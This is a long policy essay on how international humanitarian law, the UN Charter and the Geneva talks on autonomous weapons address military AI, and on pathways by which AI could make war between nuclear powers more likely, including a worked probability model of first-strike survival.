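Sovereignty is the legal principle that best fits the intrusion, but governments disagree about what it prohibits. France declared in 2019 that a foreign state's unauthorised entry into its computer systems may breach its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general had said a year earlier that he could find no specific rule against cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. Even under the French view, the victim has to detect the intrusion and identify who was responsible before it can respond, and Yang expects AI to make attribution harder.

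A government that discovers hackers in its warning network cannot tell whether they came to read its data or to blind it before an attack. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement addressed this danger but did not forbid the interference. In wartime, international humanitarian law would generally treat the network as a lawful target.

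### Advice to raise the nuclear alert

A decision-support system might wrongly classify satellite images and intercepted messages as signs that a rival is preparing to attack, and recommend a higher nuclear alert. If the leader agrees and sends more submarines to sea, the targeting rules do not apply because the leader has not attacked anyone.

The closest rule is the UN Charter's ban on threatening force. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that declaring a readiness to use force is lawful only if the use itself would be lawful. Nuclear deterrence becomes an illegal threat if the threatened force is aggressive, or if it would necessarily violate the limits on self-defence. Under this test, a government that raised its alert level because it sincerely feared an attack would have a good legal defence, even if a software error had caused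 the fear. Its rival might respond by raising its own alert level, without knowing about the error.

### A collision between uncrewed vessels

The ICRC holds that force starts an armed conflict only if it is a hostile act and not the result of a mistake. *International and noninternational armed conflicts*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, rejects this view, arguing that mistakes may have started past wars and that when regular armed forces clearly committed an act, it is unclear who would need to endorse it. If two uncrewed boats from rival navies collided because of a navigation error and one sank, the collision would be hard to describe as a resort to force on either view. The disagreement would matter more if one boat had opened fire because its software misidentified the other.

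The law of the sea governs the accident itself. Collision regulations from 1972 require vessels to keep a proper look-out, and a state whose boat was at fault may owe compensation. But Yang points out that lawyers have not settled whether uncrewed craft count as "ships" or "warships". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. This matters because other states may not seize a warship. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. The United States called the drone a sovereign vessel with immunity. China called it an unidentified device and returned it five days later.

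These rules help assign fault afterwards, but a commander may have to decide within minutes whether the collision was an attack, with no surviving crew to ask. If the commander opens fire in response, IHL will regulate the fighting from then on, but nothing in it would have prevented the fighting from starting.

### Whether the UN Charter fills the gap

Someone could argue that no further rule is needed because every war between major powers would begin with a breach of the UN Charter. This argument is stronger than any based on IHL, because the Charter's purpose is to prevent war. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, which leaves some room to consider escalation. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a state contemplating a nuclear response must bear in mind the "profound risks" of such weapons. A state contemplating a conventional strike on nuclear forces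 should arguably do the same. However, the Court declined to quantify the risks, so each government would have to judge them for itself.

The Charter's main weakness here is that it prohibits attacks but not the preparations that make them tempting. In a crisis, both governments may believe that they are defending themselves. Yang asks whether deploying an AI capability could amount to an imminent threat and so give the other side a right of preventive self-defence. If it could, the Charter would permit the early strikes that make these capabilities dangerous. Even if it could not, a state with exposed launchers would still feel pressure to strike first. Enforcement is also weak because the United States, Russia and China can each veto Security Council action.

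### The Martens clause and weapons review

Since 1899, treaties on the laws of war have included a provision named after the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, where no treaty rule applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics of military AI cite the provision because it appears to cover technology the drafters could not foresee, and the International Court of Justice called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

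Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. The 1996 opinion suggests that the clause would do little to limit strategic risk. The Court used it to confirm that IHL covers nuclear weapons, but still found no comprehensive ban on them. If the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience do not outlaw nuclear missiles in all circumstances, it is hard to see how they could outlaw software that finds those missiles. The clause also protects people from the effects of war, which a submarine crew under surveillance in peacetime has not suffered.

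The legal review of new weapons usefully takes place before a war, but it is unclear whether it covers decision-support systems, so it may not apply to software that recommends a nuclear alert. Yang notes that lawyers also dispute whether a weapon should fail the review if its use would break international law other than IHL. Even a broader review could only apply existing prohibitions, and no general prohibition covers tracking submarines on the high seas. A government could sensibly tell its reviewers to consider how a rival might react to a new system, but current law does not require this.

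### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The opinion is also the strongest legal authority for the view that IHL does limit strategic danger. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that any use must comply with IHL, and the Court said that IHL applies to weapons of the past, the present and the future. It called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules on protecting civilians and avoiding unnecessary suffering. The ICRC has since said it is extremely doubtful that anyone could ever use them lawfully, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute paper by Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025).

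The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate IHL, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against this conclusion had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists, so not all the opposition came from judges who wanted to leave nuclear powers more freedom.

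The International Court of Justice also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, noting that many states had relied on it throughout the Cold War. It took no view on whether small nuclear weapons could be lawful, because the states that defended them had not specified when their use would be justified or shown that it would not lead to escalation. The Court had said at the outset that it did not need to write "scenarios" or evaluate complex strategic information, and that it could not legislate. These limits were proper for a court, but questions about strategic risk depend largely on scenarios and strategic information.

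A government that feared losing its nuclear forces to a first strike would probably invoke the exception for a state's survival. The law is therefore least certain in the kind of crisis that launcher tracking could cause. Even a clear ban on nuclear use would cover the order to fire but not the earlier tracking, hacking and alerts.

The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. If states fulfilled this duty, they would remove the nuclear part of the danger. Until then, the duty gives no guidance on which uses of AI make existing arsenals more dangerous.

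### An inadequate law or a law with another purpose

People who want new rules for military AI often combine the claim that IHL is inadequate for AI with the separate claim that IHL was never meant to prevent war between nuclear powers.

The claim that IHL is inadequate is about how well it protects people in war. The claim is partly right, because the law is unclear about how much doubt should stop an attack and when a software update needs a new review. But in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, Rosen (2024) calls the view that existing law is sufficient for AI weapons "largely correct", provided that states clarify how it applies. Yang finds that many of the supposed problems with AI are older legal questions. The Minab strike supports Rosen and Yang on the main rules, which gave clear grounds for condemning it; the failures were in compliance and enforcement.

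The claim about purpose is much stronger. If every army fully obeyed IHL, civilians would be far safer in wartime, but the danger in all five cases would remain. Rosen calls it a "category mistake" to treat IHL as the only framework for military AI, because many systems have no direct connection to killing. For uses outside armed conflict, she turns to human rights law, which protects individuals from states. It would help a person under unlawful surveillance, but it does little to address a government's concerns about its submarines.

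Governments can exploit the confusion between the two claims. The United States, Britain and Russia have all said that IHL is sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. Even if they are right, they have not answered the concern about strategic risk. Su and colleagues suggest that a pledge to comply with IHL might be redundant for nuclear forces, since it is hard to imagine a nuclear attack that would not break international law. They think it would be more useful to limit how far states build AI into those forces.

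Rewriting IHL to protect the strategic balance could also weaken compliance with it. If the legality of an attack depended on its effect on that balance, a nuclear power could claim that its launchers, and perhaps the troops guarding them, were immune from attack while its army kept fighting. Its enemy would then have less reason to regard the rules as impartial, and armies observe the laws of war partly because they expect the same treatment in return.

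## Humanitarian weapons treaties and the talks on autonomous weapons

States can use a treaty to outlaw a weapon, not just regulate how armies use it, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many governments want to do the same for some autonomous weapons. Since 2014 they have discussed the question in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the members agreed to keep drafting a text, but did not agree to make it legally binding.

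### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

A battlefield laser can burn out a tank's optical sensors and its crew's eyes from far away. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how Sweden and Switzerland began to seek a ban on blinding lasers in 1986 and the ICRC took up the cause three years later. The ICRC did little public campaigning. It held four meetings of medical, technical and legal experts and used their findings to persuade governments. Some people thought blinding a soldier was better than killing him, but supporters of a ban answered that the blindness would be permanent, that no prosthesis could relieve it, and that it is among the injuries people dread most.

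The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up little. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, while Britain and the United States would accept only a ban on weapons designed to blind permanently. The narrower ban prevailed, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even though these can injure eyes by accident. The laser protocol is still the only outright ban on a weapon that states have negotiated inside the CCW, and they agreed to it before the weapon was in general use.

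Anti-personnel mines were a harder case, because armies already had millions of them and regarded them as ordinary defensive weapons. Aid groups and the ICRC collected figures from field hospitals and found that the problem was much larger than governments had known. They published photographs of people who had lost limbs, calculated the cost of clearing farmland, and cited studies finding that mines had a negligible effect on the outcome of conflicts. Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary. More than a thousand organisations eventually joined the campaign.

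CCW members could agree only on partial limits, which treated "smart" mines more leniently than "dumb" ones. Canada then led willing governments into separate negotiations, known as the Ottawa process. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. After 14 months, the supporters signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines.

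A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground for years, so campaigners could compare them to landmines. In 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon, only 25 states backed a Swedish declaration on them at a CCW conference. Norway still invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and they adopted a ban in 2008.

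The definition in that treaty exempts a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if, among other conditions, each bomblet can detect and engage a single target and can destroy itself if it fails to go off. The drafters therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target, which is a concern in the debate about autonomy, as an advantage, because such a bomblet is less likely to harm a civilian.

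All three campaigns were against weapons that caused injuries people could picture, that soldiers could recognise, and that most signatories believed they could do without. Where the consensus rule blocked a ban, its supporters took it to another forum. The CCW adopted the laser ban because the United States switched from opposing it to leading its supporters.

Countries near Russia have since decided that they need weapons they had given up. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All of them cited the threat from Russia, which never joined either treaty. A party at war cannot complete a withdrawal from the mine treaty until the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

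About 160 states remain in the mine treaty, so these departures have not destroyed it. But the states that left were the ones that expected to need mines, and in peacetime they had to give only six months' notice. Armies expect more from autonomous weapons than they did from mines, so a ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure from the start.

### Why autonomy fits the pattern badly

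Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against lasers and mines. They drew their framework from research on how international norms arise. It covers how a campaign describes its issue, which people and governments it mobilises, and the institution in which it seeks a rule. A good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and links the weapon to something people already condemn. Mobilisation depends heavily on a few "gatekeepers", above all Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, whose attention often determines whether governments discuss a weapon. The institution matters because its procedures determine who can speak and who can block a decision.

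The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was good at mobilising support. It began in 2013 with Human Rights Watch among its backers, and by May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. But autonomous weapons were difficult to restrict because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and an operator can use it for only part of a mission. A drone that selects its own targets may also look the same from the outside as one that a pilot steers.

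A surgeon can often recognise a mine injury, but cannot tell from a wound whether a person or an autonomous weapon chose the target. The phrase "killer robots" attracted the press, but it sounded like science fiction and helped opponents to call the talks premature. That objection has weakened. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, describes growing alarm over the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

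The campaign against autonomous weapons could rely less on existing law than the earlier campaigns could. Supporters of the laser ban could invoke the rule against unnecessary suffering, and opponents of mines could invoke the rule of distinction. An autonomous weapon does not necessarily break either rule. Its critics object mainly that it lacks meaningful human control, which no treaty yet requires.

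Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, rather than that they are indiscriminate. They also recommended asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a category of weapon that nobody can define well. Campaigners should stay in the CCW, they argued, but challenge its custom of deciding by consensus, since the convention allows majority votes. They thought it too early to move the talks elsewhere because in 2020 only 30 CCW members supported a ban and no government had taken the lead the way Canada and Norway had in the earlier campaigns.

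### What governments and campaigners want

Most governments that favour new law want a two-tier treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC supports this structure and would prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that in almost any realistic battle, such a weapon would seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would acquire them.

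The ICRC's proposed clause covers any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The first part of this wording is nearly identical to the mine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. That treaty does not ban mines designed for vehicles, and the ICRC would likewise still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a crewed tank. Limiting the clause to weapons that target people partly solves the problem of definition that Rosert and Sauer identified, because that category is much clearer than "autonomous weapons". It is still less clear than the category of anti-personnel mines, since a software update could enable a drone built to recognise tanks to recognise riflemen.

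The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, focuses mainly on weapons that target people. In a statement to the Geneva talks, Stop Killer Robots (2025) urged states to reject "the automation of killing" and to require meaningful human control over the use of force. It also asked for a broad definition of autonomous weapons, so that the rules would cover even those that are not prohibited.

The United States and Russia both oppose a binding treaty and, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, argue that existing law is enough. They differ in what they would accept instead. The United States favoured voluntary norms at the November 2026 conference, according to the legal news service JURIST. Its Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a looser standard than human control, because a commander can exercise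 judgement entirely before launch, while "control" suggests that somebody can still affect the weapon afterwards.

Russia objects to the substance of new rules as well as their legal form. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes a September 2026 meeting at which Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. He called the CCW, where Russia can block any decision, the best forum and said discussion elsewhere was counterproductive.

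No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where most governments have backed faster progress. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The resolution called for consultations in New York open to all UN members, including the many that do not belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva talks, welcomed the newcomers to these consultations. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are.

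### Indiscriminate killing and human dignity

The campaign originally argued from the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Campaigners said that machines cannot do this, so a weapon that selects its own targets is indiscriminate by nature, as a mine is. But this argument depends on the limits of a technology that keeps improving. Rosert and Sauer warn that autonomous weapons could come to comply with the law as well as remotely operated ones, or better. The argument would then help the campaign's opponents, because a commander who must take every feasible precaution would have a reason to prefer the machine. Russia's delegate has already made a similar point.

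Whether a weapon is discriminate depends on where an army uses it, but the argument also treats this as a fixed property of the weapon. A warship's anti-missile gun that is discriminate over open sea might be indiscriminate beside an airport. Surrender would remain hard to recognise even with better sensors. These points support limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and on what those weapons may attack, but not a ban on autonomy as such.

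According to the argument from dignity, an army treats its victims as objects when it lets a machine decide to kill them, because a machine that matches sensor data to a profile cannot understand, as a person can, what it means to end a life. Greater accuracy would not change this. The argument covers soldiers as well as civilians, as the laser ban does. Rosert and Sauer expect the public to react more strongly to the argument from dignity than to a dispute about error rates.

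Critics reply that much of ordinary war is just as impersonal. An artillery crew that shells a map reference does not consider the individuals there, and the law permits this if the target is military. Defenders can answer that somebody still decided to fire at that place and time. The objection about lives is harder to answer. If machines killed ten civilians in operations where soldiers would have killed twenty, requiring soldiers would mean ten more civilian deaths, and those ten people would probably not accept dignity as the reason.

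The argument from dignity is strongest against weapons that profile people and weak against weapons that attack radars or incoming missiles, so it supports the narrower ban that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want. It also applies to some weapons that are not autonomous. If Israeli officers checked the names from Lavender as briefly as Abraham's sources said, they gave these people hardly more consideration than if a machine had chosen the targets alone, although a human approved each strike.

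### The draft text from Geneva

The CCW's members gave the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which was open to all of them and met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It had to agree on "elements" for a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft of 18 December 2025. The group adopted a weaker version by consensus in September 2026.

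The December draft defines the weapons by what they can do. An autonomous weapon system combines one or more weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand. It also counts if an army uses it only to damage objects, so the word "lethal" in the weapons' name excludes very little. Rosert and Sauer trace this functional approach to American military doctrine, from which the ICRC and the campaign later took it.

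Delegates argued over the definition until the last day. In a machine-made transcript published by the United Nations, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the final wording depends on a system's capability, not its purpose or primary function. The group did not adopt proposals based on purpose. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance aircraft. According to the chair, the definition covers a weapon that officers tell to find and attack a class of objects, such as tanks, but apparently not one that they tell to attack a particular formation they have picked out.

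The prohibitions in the December draft add little to existing law, because the acts they cover would be unlawful with any weapon. States may not use autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate or that no army could use in compliance with IHL. They also may not use them to attack civilians, or when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires. The rule on effects is the most useful, because it makes clear that a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do must not launch it.

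One clause went further and would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It resembled the mine and cluster munitions treaties, which cover production and stockpiling as well as use. The chair removed it in September 2026, which Austria and Brazil regretted. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

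The clauses on human control are more specific. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and list ways to achieve it:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example through machine learning during the mission, unless a human intervenes.
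- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

This is close to the positive duty that Rosert and Sauer recommended. It would rule out a drone that an army releases over a city for a week to attack whatever it classifies as hostile, but would clearly allow the warship's anti-missile gun. However, the draft introduces the measures with "should" and does not prohibit weapons that lack human control. Human Rights Watch asks for an explicit prohibition in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

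By July 2026 the limit to military objects had been dropped. The ICRC, which had understood it to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, wants it restored. A warship is much less likely to change status than a civilian bus, which can become a military objective while it carries troops and become civilian again before the weapon strikes.

The rest of the December draft deals with preparation and responsibility. States should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train their operators and take measures against automation bias. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This requirement would help settle whether a software update needs a new legal review. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, and states must have procedures to investigate possible violations.

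The September negotiations weakened much of this. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text keeps a definition, affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development and replaced references to international law in general with references to IHL alone. The text no longer mentions ethical considerations, so the dignity argument has had little success in Geneva. It also no longer requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, although the ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

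Governments interpret even the remaining text differently. Before its adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The consensus is therefore weaker than the chair suggested by calling the text a "monumental result". The clauses would still be valuable in a treaty, because commanders can follow and courts can apply limits on area, duration and number of attacks.

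### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that wanted to move to negotiations on a binding treaty. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of its 128. At the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but JURIST describes it as the number of states supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, and being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than wanting to start them.

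Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to obtain a mandate for treaty negotiations. The United States and Russia opposed it, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. When the group has finished, states will decide whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

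The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair. Elaborating an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements for one, but the states that blocked a treaty in 2026 will be able to block it again in 2028.

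Supporters could take the talks out of the CCW, as states did with the mine treaty. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to do so, and conditions are better than in 2020. Rosert and Sauer cite a theory that a new norm spreads once about a third of all states support it, if they include influential states. The 98 supporting states make up about half of the UN's membership, but the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, are opposed.

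Majority voting inside the CCW, which Rosert and Sauer preferred, would not solve this problem, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it and the outvoted powers could stay out. The mine treaty changed the behaviour of some states that never joined, because using mines became shameful. Shame would be less effective here, since an army accused of using an autonomous weapon could say that an operator had chosen the target, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this. A treaty without the major powers might still protect civilians by restraining the many other states that are buying drones, but it would do little to make war between the major powers less likely.

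### What even a strong treaty would omit

The treaty would not cover most uses of AI that create strategic risk, even if the major powers joined and it contained everything in the December draft and the ICRC's additions.

The definition covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. It therefore excludes decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, which only propose targets. The clause on automation bias applies only to autonomous weapons, although officers who approve a program's recommendations are at least as likely to defer to it. An earlier draft, from July 2024, explicitly excluded "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, quoted and agreed with that sentence in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024).

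The same requirement excludes intelligence work. Software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers does not engage targets, however accurate it is. The draft could apply if an army connected that software to missiles that fired without further human action, because together they would be an integrated combination of weapons and other components. If an officer had to approve each strike, the treaty would not apply, but the country that owned the launchers would have almost as much to fear.

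The December draft does not mention cyber operations. A lawyer might argue that malicious code that chose and wrecked a power station by itself was a weapon engaging a target, but the clauses on geographical scope, perimeters and self-destruction fit physical weapons much better. Code that only copied data from an early-warning network, or waited there for orders, would not engage a target. The prohibitions would not cover it either, since they rest on IHL, which generally does not apply to such an intrusion in peacetime.

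The draft also leaves out nuclear command. The CCW concerns conventional weapons, and a bracketed phrase at the start of the draft's definition limits it to the convention's scope. A machine that launched nuclear missiles when its sensors detected an attack would meet the rest of the definition, but a government could argue that the treaty does not cover nuclear arms. Software that gave a president a false warning would not meet even the rest of the definition, because the president would make the decision to launch.

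The treaty would also do little about armed autonomous weapons that threaten a rival's nuclear forces. The draft does not limit how many such weapons a state may own or how close to a rival it may station them in peacetime. The ICRC's strictest proposals would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and are not people. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles meets both conditions, so a navy could build a fleet of autonomous vessels to hunt such submarines and still comply with the treaty.

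## How AI could make war between nuclear powers more likely

Autonomous vessels that hunt a rival's missile submarines create strategic risk only if they change what a government decides to do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traced how military AI could affect such decisions in *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023). CNAS preferred the term "strategic risks" to "strategic stability", which has many competing definitions.

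In a 2023 report, CNAS named five "pathways" by which military AI could increase the danger between the United States and China: separate improvements that together give China a military edge; effects on decisions and information; uncrewed autonomous systems; intelligence and surveillance; and command, control and communications. Jacob Stokes, the lead author, discussed nuclear weapons under their own heading in his testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). Researchers have since tested how language models behave when they play leaders in a nuclear crisis. Writers on more advanced AI have also warned that a country might attack a rival's AI projects to stop the rival from pulling ahead.

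The CNAS list groups the dangers mostly by type of technology. They can also be grouped by how a war would start, which gives five chains of events. These begin with a state's loss of confidence in its ability to retaliate, too little time to decide, an accident between autonomous systems, corrupted information, or a sudden shift in military advantage. Each chain has a step that is less plausible than the others.

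### Loss of confidence in retaliation

A country that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has a reason to fire early in a crisis. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, calls this a "use it or lose it" dilemma. The country might also raise its alert level or let more officers order a launch, and its rival might attack before these preparations were complete. Su and colleagues point out that the attacker could use conventional weapons, since AI could improve both the search for mobile launchers and the guidance of long-range missiles.

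To see how the danger grows, suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (*p*) | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | effectively zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
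| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 destroys 40 more launchers on average, but at least one is still almost certain to survive and be able to retaliate. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 destroys only nine more on average, but gives the attacker more than a one-in-three chance of destroying them all. Smaller forces become vulnerable at much lower values of *p*. With 20 launchers, the chance that none survives is already 12 per cent when *p* is 0.9, and it is 82 per cent when *p* is 0.99.

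Even a perfect search algorithm would not disarm an opponent by itself, because the weapons must also arrive and work. If the attacker finds every launcher but each weapon succeeds nine times in ten, *p*, the chance of destroying a given launcher, is 0.9. Sending two weapons at each launcher raises *p* to 0.99, provided that the weapons fail independently. If the attacker also has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking each launcher, *p* falls to 0.98, and the chance of destroying an entire force of 100 launchers falls to about 13 per cent.

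The calculation's least realistic assumption is that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. One kind of netting might fool the attacker's software everywhere, or one cyberattack might cut every launcher off from its orders. Suppose the attacker's system has an even chance of working well, with *p* at 0.99, or badly, with *p* at 0.81. The average *p* is still 0.9 and the expected number of survivors 10, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the system works badly, about 19 launchers survive. Shared causes of failure make both complete success and disaster more likely for the attacker, who cannot know beforehand which to expect.

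Decoys use up an attacker's warheads. If each of 100 launchers has four decoys that the attacker cannot tell from the real thing, there are 500 possible targets, and 200 warheads that never fail would destroy 40 launchers on average and leave 60. Hardening also means an attacker needs more warheads, even if it knows where the silos are. If concrete cuts a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 0.9 to 0.7, then on average 30 silos in 100 survive one warhead each, and 9 survive two.

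Submarines change the result most. With *p* at 0.99 for the 100 launchers, adding four submarines at sea cuts the chance of destroying the whole force from 37 per cent to about 2 per cent if the attacker has an even chance of sinking each submarine. If that chance is one in five, the attacker's chance of destroying the whole force falls to 0.06 per cent. Missile defences help the attacker. With *p* at 0.9, and defences that stop 80 per cent of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers, the chance that no missile gets through is about 13 per cent, compared with a 0.003 per cent chance that no launcher survives.

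### Whether AI can end second-strike security

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work as planned in an attack that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Fearon doubts that any AI, however capable, could reliably estimate the odds of success. In the calculation, this would mean that an attacker cannot learn whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.99 without starting the war.

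Fearon also expects the other side to respond. A general can choose a route by tossing a coin, and software cannot predict the result without information about the toss. If sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow. Edward Geist of RAND, whose book Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that combining data from so many sensors may be too complex for any computer, particularly if the defender keeps adding decoys.

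Stokes told the commission in 2024 that using AI to track mobile missiles and submarines was still theoretical but could become feasible in the medium term, especially in combination with new sensors. Qi thinks depriving a rival of its second strike is becoming "both a possibility and a temptation".

Fearon's argument is more convincing than the opposing one for large, mixed arsenals, because the physical steps are hard and the attacker needs nearly all of them to succeed. His case is weaker for a country with a few launchers and no submarines at sea, and for the years between a breakthrough in tracking and the response to it. He concedes that AI might weaken a country's second strike until it adapts its forces, and that the responses could be dangerous. A country that feared for its communications might program its missiles in advance to need no further contact after launch. One that feared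 missile defences might hide small nuclear devices in its rival's cities.

The least plausible step in this argument is therefore that an attacker would be confident it could disarm its rival. The owner of the launchers would need much less evidence to become alarmed, because it cannot learn the true value of *p* either and has to consider that it might be 0.99. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues more generally that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do. A planned first strike is improbable, as Fearon says, and the greater danger is mutual fear in a crisis that has already begun. AI can also have effects outside a crisis. Chinese experts worry that American AI could expose their country's nuclear forces, and Stokes suggests that this may be one reason China is expanding them.

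### Too little time to decide

AI shortens the time an army needs to find targets, plan attacks and carry them out. Its opponent then has less time to work out what is happening, so it makes its own decisions faster or delegates them to software and junior officers. People check those decisions less, and a local clash can grow before political leaders understand it. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports, from a review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, that many Chinese defence experts fear rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

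It is doubtful that faster software forces a leader to decide faster, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents however fast the software is. If analysts take ten minutes to assess a warning and software takes one, the leader gains nine minutes, although this helps only if the assessment is right.

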